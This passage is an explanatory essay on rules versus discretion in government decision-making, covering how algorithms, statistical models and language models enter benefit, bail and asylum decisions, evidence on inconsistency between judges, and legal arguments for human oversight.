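# Algorithms and human judgement in government decisions: why each is justified, and why policies that require both are hard to evaluate

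## How officials decide by rules and by discretion, and where algorithms enter

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, which family a child protection worker visits, and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Many of these decisions now involve algorithms, which are procedures that a computer follows to turn information about a case into a decision, a score or text. Governments adopt algorithms partly because a computer applies the same criteria to every case. Many governments also require human oversight, in which a person reviews the algorithm's output in each case and can change the outcome. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the hope behind such policies as "the best of both worlds", in which decisions are consistent because a computer is used and a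 person still considers the circumstances of each case.

These two aims were in conflict long before officials had computers. Lawyers know the conflict as the choice between rules and standards.

### Rules and standards

A rule fixes in advance which facts decide a case. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. Whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they drove faster than that. A standard leaves the official to judge how the requirement applies.

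Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit on the 41st day, when the law allows only 30. The payroll office at her old firm had wrongly told her that she must first wait for a document. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the official only has to count the days, and refuses the claim. If the law instead accepts late claims from people with a good reason for the delay, the official must also consider whether it was sensible to trust the payroll office and whether she asked anyone else when the document failed to arrive. Two careful officials could hear the same explanation and disagree about whether her reason was good enough.

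Canada applies a test of this kind to late claims for unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's guidance, the *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles*, defines "good cause" for a late claim as doing what a reasonable person would do to find out their rights and duties. The claimant has to prove good cause for the whole period of the delay. Wrong information from a payroll adviser may be enough, depending on how credible her account is and what she did next. Assuming that the document had to come first, without asking anyone, is not enough. The Government of Canada also tells officials that they cannot set a time limit beyond which good cause becomes impossible, because individual circumstances always count.

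The Canadian official's decision takes judgement, but the official must find that good cause either existed or did not, and may not compromise for a claimant with a partial excuse. Discretion in the strict sense is the further authority to choose between lawful outcomes in an individual case. A law under which an agency "may" take money from a debtor's bank account confers discretion, because the agency could lawfully do something else. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, start from a 1969 definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, which covers any freedom to choose "among possible courses of action and inaction".

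Many laws fall between a fixed deadline and an open test. The American Social Security Administration (2017) gives its judges examples of good cause for late filing, such as serious illness, a death in the family or records lost in a fire, and adds that other reasons may count. Britain went further towards a rule in April 1997, when it replaced a good cause test for late benefit claims with a list of special reasons in regulations. In Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Keith Bradley called the old test "administratively onerous". Rules can also be more generous than standards. According to the same answer, people who claimed a retirement pension or child benefit late could have the claim backdated automatically, without showing a special reason.

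Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the choice in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to settle the cases beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, because someone has to work out what they mean each time. The more often a question comes up, the more a rule saves, which is one reason large benefit agencies like rules. Kaplow also separates this choice from how detailed a law is. A deadline with forty exceptions is still a rule if the legislature wrote the exceptions before the claims came in. A conventional program can apply forty exceptions easily, but it has much more trouble with a requirement whose content nobody has settled yet.

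### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called the people who apply these requirements street-level bureaucrats. They include teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges, who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that their decisions, taken together, effectively become the agency's policy. For example, a legislature may require late claimants to have a good reason, but how hard it is to get a late claim accepted depends on which reasons the clerks believe.

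Such officials have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each case. Green, following Lipsky, calls this an "essential paradox" because doing more of one means doing less of the other. Lipsky observed that reformers limit discretion at some times and increase it at others. In his example, some health planners were writing a programmed format for ambulance dispatch while others were replacing untrained admission clerks with health professionals, who would be more sensitive to patients' needs.

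Lipsky gave three reasons for keeping officials' discretion. Some situations, such as a police officer's hostile encounter, are too complicated to script. Others call for a response to the person, as when a court considers the circumstances of a particular offence. His third, less flattering reason was that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion either. Lipsky found welfare regulations so long, and so often revised, that workers could follow only the most basic of them.

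Lipsky argued that huge caseloads forced officials with discretion to process people in bulk. At best they did this fairly, and at worst they relied on favouritism and stereotypes. The human alternative to an algorithm is therefore usually an official with a full waiting room and little time for each claimant.

### From the street to the system

Society has left some kinds of decision about people to "machines and programmed formats", though Lipsky thought it was not prepared to do so. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in two Dutch agencies and distinguished three types of organisation. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide the cases and computers at most keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that structures the case and proposes or produces the decision. In a system-level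 bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design the systems, manage the process, or deal with questions and objections.

Student grants went through all three. Officials in the early scheme knew many of their students and had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Computers arrived in the 1960s, first to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s the responsible official mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a detailed new statute in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. From the mid-1990s the clerks began to disappear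 too, as students entered their own data and the system drew on other agencies' records.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the penalty or drop the case, and a judge could look at all the circumstances. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends out a fixed fine. Drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have some chance of a reduction, but after 1990 the law no longer allowed it.

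As the missing sign shows, the legislature changed the law along with the technology. It moved ordinary speeding from criminal law, which required an individual assessment, to administrative law, which did not. Bovens and Zouridis point out that law with an if/then structure is easy to translate into code, unlike law that lists interests for an official to weigh. So a comparison of outcomes before and after automation often compares two laws as well as two ways of deciding.

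Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later applied the system-level label to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions. A later section discusses whether discretion disappears in such organisations or moves to the people who design the systems.

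### Three kinds of system

The Dutch computers ran on rules that people had written. Agencies now use other kinds of software too, and the word "algorithm" covers all of them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, but three groups are enough for most questions about officials and oversight.

The oldest kind of algorithm in government is law written as code. The program takes facts about a case, such as the dates of dismissal and claim, and returns a decision or an amount. The legislature sets the criteria, and programmers and agency lawyers settle whatever it leaves vague. Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California work this way, and Rystrøm and colleagues attribute their failures mostly to wrongly coded rules or code that distorted the policy. Correct code can also do harm. Rystrøm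 and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

To build a statistical model, developers choose an outcome to predict and a set of records of past cases. The computer then finds the combination of facts that best predicts that outcome and uses it to score new cases. No person decides how much each fact should weigh. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 using a model fitted to old child welfare records. Experts can inspect the weights in the Allegheny model, but they cannot usefully do so in more complex models. A statistical model could estimate how likely past officials would have been to accept the woman's late claim, but that is a prediction about officials, and someone must still decide what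 score is high enough to act on.

Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, call these two approaches "top down" translation of existing policy and "bottom up" development of policy from data. Language models fit neither description well. They take in text and produce text, such as a summary of a file, a draft letter or an answer to a question. Usually an outside company has trained the model on a vast range of material, and the agency adds instructions. An agency could give such a model the words "good reason for delay" and get back a fluent answer without anyone having settled what the words mean. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on models of this kind, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Even a summary can affect a decision. If a summary of the woman's file leaves out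 the payroll office's mistake, the official may refuse her claim in good faith, although officially the software will have decided nothing. Some agencies are going further and building agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Estonia, for example, is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot so that it can query government data to deal with a citizen's request.

### What is left for the person

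Whether an agency uses hand-written code or a statistical score, it can let the software issue decisions directly or have it advise a caseworker.

In some arrangements no person looks at the case before the decision takes effect. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* (2021) describes how the revenue agency of New South Wales, Australia, collected unpaid fines with garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from the debtor's account. The agency's computers selected the debtors and sent the banks a file of orders every night. The debtors got no prior notice.

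Other agencies have a person review a decision on request. Dutch speeding fines go out automatically, but the driver can appeal to a prosecutor, who is then the first person to consider the case. Such appeals are rare, according to Bovens and Zouridis. Under this arrangement, an error stands if the citizen does not notice and contest it.

In decision support, the official takes the decision and the system supplies a score, a classification or a recommendation. For example, a judge may read a risk score before deciding on bail, and can override the algorithm by departing from its recommendation. The official's formal role may not reflect what happens in practice. The Dutch grants officer who pressed the button was still formally responsible for each assessment. Because of such cases, some laws treat a decision as solely automated unless human involvement was meaningful. Partial help from a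 computer may even be worse than complete automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on expert systems, programs that apply coded legal rules, which found that most errors arose when the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

### Consistency, accuracy and legality

People who praise or criticise these systems often confuse consistency, accuracy and legality. Consistency means deciding relevantly similar cases in the same way, whether or not the decision is correct. Accuracy means deciding cases correctly. Legality means that the public body had the power to make the decision, and that the proper person used that power in the proper way.

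Suppose a programmer counts the 30 days from the last day of work, but the statute counts them from the later date of the final pay slip. The program treats every claimant the same way, and it gives the wrong answer to everyone who falls between the two cutoffs. Accuracy is easy to define here because the rule determines the right answer. Reasonable officials may disagree about the right answer under a "good reason" test. For a statistical model, accuracy usually means that the predicted event happened, which does not establish that the decision was right.

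Code can also repeat a legal mistake. The Dutch student grants system contained a reading of the travel expense provisions that an administrative court rejected. That correction depended on a case reaching a judge. As Albiston and colleagues observe, there is no "code court" to rule on whether a particular implementation is correct.

The garnishee orders show that a system can act unlawfully without miscalculating anything. The state's Fines Act allowed an authorised person to make an order only if that person was satisfied that enforcement was authorised, and said that the person "may" make one. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, by which time its computers were applying the same programmed rules to every debtor. Some people found their accounts empty, including people whose only income was welfare payments. Senior lawyers consulted by the NSW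 Ombudsman concluded that the automated process had been unlawful from early 2016 until March 2019, because no authorised person had satisfied themselves that enforcement was authorised or used their discretion over whether to make an order. On their reasoning, an order was unlawful even if the debtor owed the full amount.

From March 2019 the agency had a staff member approve orders in bulk after checking a report that marked the legal criteria with traffic-light colours. The lawyers doubted that this was enough, because someone who approved a batch on seeing green might not have been satisfied in the way the law required, or have made any real choice. According to the NSW Government's summary, the Ombudsman later found that the system was unlawful up to March 2019 and that the agency's conduct over the next three years was wrong because it had not given its decision makers complete information.

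## The case for algorithms: deciding like cases alike

People who favour algorithms in government usually begin with the role of luck in who decides a case. Suppose one clerk would accept a payroll office's mistake as a good reason for a late claim, and the clerk at the next desk would not. Whether the woman who claimed on the 41st day is paid then depends on which of them picks up her file. She cannot choose the clerk, and if she is refused, she will probably never learn that the other one would have paid her.

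Lawyers objected to decisions that depend on who makes them long before anyone proposed using a computer. In 1940 the US Attorney General, Robert Jackson, told Congress that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on the personality of the judge. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, opens by quoting Jackson and gives three reasons for deciding like cases alike. Fairness to the parties requires it. Consistency also makes results predictable, so people can settle most disputes without fighting them out in court. And under the rule of law, officials are supposed to decide by common norms, whatever their own attitudes or ideology.

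Predictability matters to benefit claimants too. If an agency publishes a fixed formula, an adviser can work out the answer before the client applies, which isn't possible when the decision depends on which clerk handles the claim.

### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein put this complaint in statistical terms in their 2021 book *Noise*. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same, unlike bias, which is error that leans in one direction. In a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein described several sources of noise among judges who decide benefit and asylum claims. Some judges are stricter than others overall. Judges also differ in which claims they doubt. One may doubt claims based on depression or anxiety but readily accept chronic pain, while a colleague does the reverse. The same judge may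 also be strict when tired and lenient when happy.

Differences in pattern are easy to miss because the two judges in Sunstein's example could grant the same share of claims and still disagree about who should get the money.

Whether strictness counts as bias or noise depends on whether we consider one judge or the whole system. A reviewer of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls a single judge's tendency towards leniency or stringency a bias. But a claimant who does not yet know which judge she will get could be assigned a strict or a lenient one, and that variation between judges is noise in the system as a whole.

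Sunstein told an interviewer that algorithms "give the same answer every time", so they cannot be noisy, although they may be biased and make big mistakes. Sunstein (2022) concludes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate noise.

This is true of a fixed formula with fixed inputs, but officials often supply the inputs. If one clerk records the woman's story as "misinformed by employer" and another records it as "did not know the rules", the program will treat the same story as two different cases. An agency that updates its model in June may give a June claimant a different answer from a May claimant with the same facts. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same file can produce two different summaries. An agency that buys such a system for consistency has to test whether it treats like cases alike.

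### How far officials differ

The direct way to measure noise is to give the same file to many officials. Real cases usually go to a single official, so researchers compare officials' approval rates instead. But a judge who grants 80% of claims may have heard better claims than a judge who grants 20%.

Random assignment largely removes this difficulty. Suppose 40% of the applicants in one court have strong claims, and the court assigns cases at random. A judge who hears several hundred cases will get about 40% strong claims, give or take a few percentage points. Chance can therefore explain a small gap between two judges' grant rates, but a very large gap must come mostly from differences between the judges.

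The American immigration courts came close to these conditions. Administrators distributed cases to even out the workload, mostly through an automated process and without regard to merit. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years, concentrating on countries whose nationals often win asylum. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. One Miami judge granted 27 of 958 claims from all the selected countries combined. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 6% to 91%, and the court average was 52%.

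Comparisons between courts are weaker evidence. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but different kinds of applicant may live in the two places. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason, however, why Orlando should attract so many more genuine applicants. Even within a court, assignment was not perfectly random, because administrators placed some cases by hand. In a 2008 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, therefore adjusted statistically for other factors and still found large gaps. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum before the government tried to remove them were at least four times as likely to win with the judge most likely to grant asylum as with the judge least likely to.

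The spread between judges has lasted. TRAC, a research project that obtains and analyses government records, publishes rates for each judge over six-year periods. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives rates of 97.1% and 4.8% for two judges in San Francisco, and 92.4% and 2.6% for two in New York. In 2007, according to TRAC, one New York judge had denied 91.6% of claims and some colleagues as few as 9.5%. The recent figures are raw rates, so they do not account for differences in the nationality and legal representation of the people whose claims each judge heard. Two judges may also have sat mainly under different governments' policies within the same six years.

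Decisions about disability benefits show a similar range. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a 2011 study in which the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security Administration office had grant rates ranging from under 10% to over 90%. The rates alone don't show how much of this variation comes from the judges and how much from the cases they heard, but the cases would have to differ enormously to explain all of it.

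None of these studies shows which judges were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly while many stricter colleagues lower the average. They rejected enforced quotas and recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, neither of which needs an algorithm. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, a response to their study, Legomsky asked whether consistency is worth its drawbacks. He concluded that people must sometimes live with unequal justice "because the alternatives are worse", a conclusion that Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) calls controversial.

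A defender of discretion could also reply that judges differ because they attend to the person in front of them, which no formula can do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates there decide whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or to demand money. The standard for misdemeanours is that they may demand money only on "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public.

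Manchanda and colleagues tried to reproduce the decisions of 21 magistrates in 22,361 cases, using a small decision tree for each magistrate. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, in this case about facts such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the decisions. This result overstates how closely the magistrates followed simple rules, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree for that magistrate could predict.

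The trees differed from one magistrate to another. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the outcomes agreed 76% of the time if the same magistrate heard both cases and about 55% of the time if different magistrates did. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so two cases drawn at random from the whole set would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). That makes a coin toss a poor benchmark for the 55% figure, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. The figure may be below 71% because the matched sample gave every pair of magistrates equal weight, whatever their caseloads. The drop from 76% to 55% is more informative than either number alone, though some of it may reflect differences between the cases, since the researchers found that the magistrates had not received quite the same mix.

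Even so, the inconsistency does not seem to have brought most of these defendants individual attention. They faced something like 21 unwritten rules, and which one applied depended on which judge heard the case. If discretion usually works this way in busy courts, a court that does without a single published formula is using many private ones instead.

The removed cases complicate this conclusion. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found clerical errors, records from other counties, and details from the hearing that were not in the database. In two family assault cases with similar database entries, a man who had made threats and slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby did not. A formula that used only the database would have treated the two cases alike.

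### Prejudice and misplaced weight

Officials can also err in the same direction, and comparing their decisions with one another will not reveal it. The best-known evidence that an algorithm could correct such errors comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They built a model that predicted a defendant's risk from information the judge also had at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal history, and compared bail decisions based on its predictions with those the judges made.

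Sunstein summarised the results in a lecture, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023). The researchers estimated that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court. Strict judges were not strict only with the most dangerous people, and they could have prevented as much crime while jailing fewer than half as many.

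Sunstein attributes much of the gap to what he calls current offence bias. Judges treated high-risk defendants as safe when the latest charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the study, later found that judges were also more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed in their mugshots, even after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour and demographics. A tidy appearance is not a legal ground for release, and an agency can keep it out of a formula by leaving out the photograph.

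The bail figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers had to infer it from defendants whom judges did release. Sunstein describes the predicted event as crime, whereas Manchanda and colleagues describe it as failure to appear in court. Sunstein notes that the two are closely correlated, but missing a hearing is less serious than committing an assault. The comparison also assumes that the model's decisions would be carried out. A later section discusses what happens when judges see a score but may ignore it.

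A formula can also be biased. Sunstein accepts in *Governing by Algorithm?* that discrimination may affect both the inputs and the event the algorithm predicts. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model that predicts rearrest will consistently rate members of that group as more dangerous. He argues that a properly constructed algorithm could still do much to eliminate discrimination. That depends on someone finding the bias and having the authority to fix it.

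### Criteria that people can inspect and correct

Defenders of algorithms argue that faults are easier to find and fix in a formula than in a workforce. Nobody can run a judge through 100,000 test cases to see whether the judge's stated reasons match the decisions. Manchanda and colleagues observe that researchers can test a formula this way and check the results for each group. They add that appeal courts usually defer to trial judges, which makes a judge's habits hard to correct. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) similarly argues that agencies may find it easier to change one shared algorithm than to retrain many officials.

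Coglianese also argues that algorithms can strengthen democratic control. A legislature that relies on thousands of officials to run a national programme has to worry that some will shirk, take bribes or pursue their own aims. A machine learning system has no private interests, and it works only if someone has stated its objective mathematically. Coglianese expects this requirement to push legislatures to write clearer statutes. But it could also weaken democratic control if programmers settle what a vague statute leaves open and voters never hear of it.

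Supporters disagree about how much of the formula people need to see. Manchanda and colleagues accept only simple, public formulas in criminal justice. They blame secrecy for much of the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. They suggest that the dispute about its fairness might not have occurred if lawyers and judges had known that the score depended largely on age and criminal history.

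Coglianese argues that an agency could justify a complex model without explaining how it works, by stating the model's objective and showing that it meets that objective at least as well as the existing process. Similarly, an inspector who fines a food company for storing perishable goods too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate but need not explain how it works. He suggests testing the model on randomly selected cases that officials also decide, and having panels of experts examine the disagreements.

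Comparing an algorithm to a thermometer works best where its output can be checked independently. A bail model's forecasts can be compared with what released defendants went on to do. A decision on a late benefit claim can be checked only against the opinions of other officials, whose disagreement was the reason for wanting an algorithm. An expert panel may settle some of these cases, but it does so by exercising judgement, and claimants who want to challenge the result still need to know which facts counted against them.

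### When the shared criterion is wrong

Coglianese and Lai argue in reply to critics that every system makes mistakes, so the fair comparison is between algorithms and officials as they actually perform. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), they ask whether human algorithms or digital ones will work better. There is a standard way to make that comparison when the decision is a number and the right number is known.

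Take the error in each decision, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and it always splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Here bias is the average error, and noise variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. To see why the formula holds, we can write each error as the bias plus a remainder. Squaring this gives the bias squared, the remainder squared, and twice the product of the bias and the remainder. The remainders average zero, so the product term averages zero too.

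Suppose 300 people are each entitled to an award of 50. Three officials decide 100 cases each. One always awards 40, one 50 and one 60. A program would award everyone 44.

| | Three officials | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | −6 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 36 |
| Noise variance | 66.7 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 66.7 | 36 |
| People underpaid | 100 | 300 |
| Total paid (15,000 due) | 15,000 | 13,200 |

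The program's mean squared error is slightly more than half the officials', although it underpays everyone. It would still have a lower error than the officials if it awarded 42.

This result depends partly on the choice of measure. Squaring makes one error of 10 as bad as a hundred errors of 1, which penalises the two officials who are furthest out. If we average the size of the errors without squaring them, the program's lead shrinks, with an average error of 6 against the officials' 6.7. Both measures treat overpayments and underpayments of the same size as equally bad. If people live on the award and only underpayment matters, the officials do better, with an average shortfall of 3.3 per person against the program's 6. Sunstein acknowledged in the interview with The Regulatory Review that where algorithms cannot eliminate error, society may have to decide whether it is worse to refuse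 deserving people or to pay undeserving ones.

The program does have some benefits. Nobody receives 20 less than a neighbour with the same entitlement, and everyone can predict their award. The mistake is the same in every case, so one successful challenge could correct them all if the agency then added 6 to the formula. Correcting the officials would mean persuading one to be more generous and another to be less generous, then checking that they stayed that way.

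But someone first has to know that 50 is the right award. Two claimants who compare letters from the officials will see that something is wrong, but letters from the program will match. Noise can be measured from the spread between decisions, while measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. This helps explain why there is so much more evidence about variation between judges than about whether judges as a group are too strict or too generous. An agency that removes the variation may leave the larger error in place, and a computer can then repeat that error across a whole caseload, as some of the public systems in a later section did.

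People can also become more consistent without becoming more correct. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges granted asylum in 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026. Fewer than half of the judges deciding asylum cases that fiscal year had served before President Trump took office. Among the 130 who had decided cases in every year since 2021, three-quarters were denying a larger share than before, by an average of 33 percentage points. Two judges who each grant 5.5% of the same claims can disagree about at most 11% of them, while two who each grant half could disagree about all of them. Applicants' outcomes may therefore depend less on which judge hears the case than they did in 2007, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the judges are right more often.

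## The case for human judgement: responding to the individual case

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only because one official made the effort to check the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and finds it troubling, but he argues against a general right to have a person decide.

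People draw at least four arguments from stories like Taylor's, and often merge them. First, an official can correct a rule that gives the wrong result in a case nobody foresaw. Second, an official can judge Taylor on her own circumstances instead of relying, as a program does, on the records she resembles. Third, the agency owed her a chance to learn what it held against her and to answer it. Fourth, someone had to decide whether her file deserved extra time while other applicants were waiting.

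### Cases that the rule's authors did not foresee

The oldest of these arguments is Aristotle's, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A legislator has to write in general terms that suit the usual case, but human affairs vary too much for general terms to suit every case. Some cases will therefore fall under the words of a law even though the legislator would have treated them differently had he known of them. The judge should then decide as the legislator would have if he had been present. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone.

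The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a modern version of this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture" and gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts. And because they never imagined the toy car, they have not decided how to weigh quiet in the park against the child's enjoyment. Someone has to make that choice when the case arises.

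Citron applied this argument to software in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article. A program fixes the outcome for each set of facts beforehand, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules, even if the legislature wrote a standard. She concluded that agencies should not automate policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances, because programmers cannot anticipate what people will plead. She also feared that agencies would choose rules because they are cheap and convenient, whether or not they give better results. She cites a legal services worker who said that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

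### A fact with no field

The woman who claimed unemployment benefit on the 41st day could easily run into this problem. Suppose the law accepts late claims from people with a good reason, and the agency moves the claim form online. The form asks for the date her job ended, the date of her claim, and a reason for the delay from a list: illness, a death in the family, lost records, or none of these. She claimed late because the payroll office told her to wait for a document, so she ticks "none of these". The program then refuses her claim because it came after the 30-day limit.

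The program never received the fact that might have won her the case. Someone who tested the program against her form would find no fault, because every entry on the form is true and the code does what its programmers intended.

The agency could add "wrong information from an employer" to the list. But under the Canadian test described earlier, her claim also depends on how credible her account is and what she did when the document did not arrive. A ticked box can't establish either, and if it were enough, late claimants would soon learn to tick it. The next claimant may have had wrong advice from the agency's own helpline, which the list would still not cover.

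Forms can also contain questions that no law requires. Colorado's benefits system made caseworkers state whether a homeless person claiming food stamps was a "beggar", although Citron found no federal or state policy that required them to ask. Citron could not tell whether a denial of food stamps in Colorado resulted from the answer about begging or from programmers wrongly excluding people who were staying with relatives. Federal law counted people as homeless if they were staying in someone else's home for up to 90 days.

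A new field, or an official who listens, helps only if the law makes the fact count, as a strict 30-day limit would not.

### The duty to keep listening

Common-law courts have turned part of this argument into a legal rule. When a statute gives an official discretion, the official may adopt a policy about how to use it but must remain willing to consider exceptions. Lawyers call a refusal to consider them "fettering" the discretion.

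The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The government could give grants towards new industrial equipment, and had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The company lost. Lord Reid accepted that a department with a great many applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will always listen to anyone with something new to say.

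The rule still allows a good deal of automation. A program may apply the £25 limit to every applicant who has nothing new to say. The agency breaks the rule if an applicant with something new to say cannot reach anyone, or reaches only someone with no power to depart from the policy. The garnishee orders in New South Wales were open to this objection, since nobody considered whether to spare any of the debtors. Providing a box for further information, and giving staff the power to act on what they read there, would largely satisfy the rule.

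The rule gives limited protection, and British Oxygen was still refused a grant after getting a hearing. A legislature can also avoid the rule by removing the discretion, as the Dutch did for speeding fines. Strictly speaking, the rule does not cover the woman's claim, because whether she had a good reason is not a matter of discretion. An agency that ignored her reason would be misapplying the statute.

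Willingness to make exceptions can also make decisions less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ended the binding force of the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. Judges became freer to fit the sentence to the offender. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq doubts that judges were responding to real differences between offenders, and he has good reason to. Careful individual judgement would make sentences vary more from one offender to another, but it should not make one judge much harsher than a colleague who hears a similar mix of cases.

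The power to make exceptions can be narrower than the one these judges gained. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that a judge might follow a rule in most cases and override it when the data contain errors or when unusual facts make the rule unreliable.

### Language models and the missing field

Citron was writing about programs that could accept only the facts their designers had provided fields for. A language model can read the woman's account in her own words, compare it with her emails to the payroll office, and ask her what she did next.

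Nevada planned to use such a model for disputed unemployment claims. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool uses the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. At least one human referee reviews each recommendation and signs the decision if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The stated aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes can hardly reread a long transcript, and knows that disagreement will lead to an investigation.

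Models of this kind considerably weaken the first argument. If the only problem is that there was no field for a relevant fact, software that reads free text solves it, and may do so better than a busy clerk. Aristotle says the judge has to work out what the legislator would have wanted, but his argument doesn't show that only a person can do this well.

Hart's second reason is harder to answer. If the legislature never decided whether it is reasonable to trust a payroll office for six weeks, the model's answer is a new choice about what the law should require. A clerk's answer would be too, but the legislature gave the authority to make that choice to the clerk's office, not to the company that trained the model. The agency could adopt the model's answers as its own policy, but then officials would have to know what that policy was and be able to defend it.

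An agency that lets a model weigh anything a claimant writes also gives up some of the consistency it wanted from a computer. Two people with the same history may get different decisions because one of them writes better. The agency can check for this by giving the model the same history in different words.

### Judging a person on their own circumstances

A rule may also seem to wrong someone even when the people who wrote it foresaw her case, because it treats her as one of a type. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, discusses this idea as individual justice, which holds that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalisations about groups they happen to belong to. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

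The argument against algorithms is that a statistical model represents a person as a set of features. It gives the same result to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them. Using 500 features instead of five makes the group smaller but doesn't remove this defect, because each person's result still depends on what happened to others in the group. Binns suggests that a person in the process may be able to do better by looking at information that the algorithm ignores and by reasoning about mitigating circumstances.

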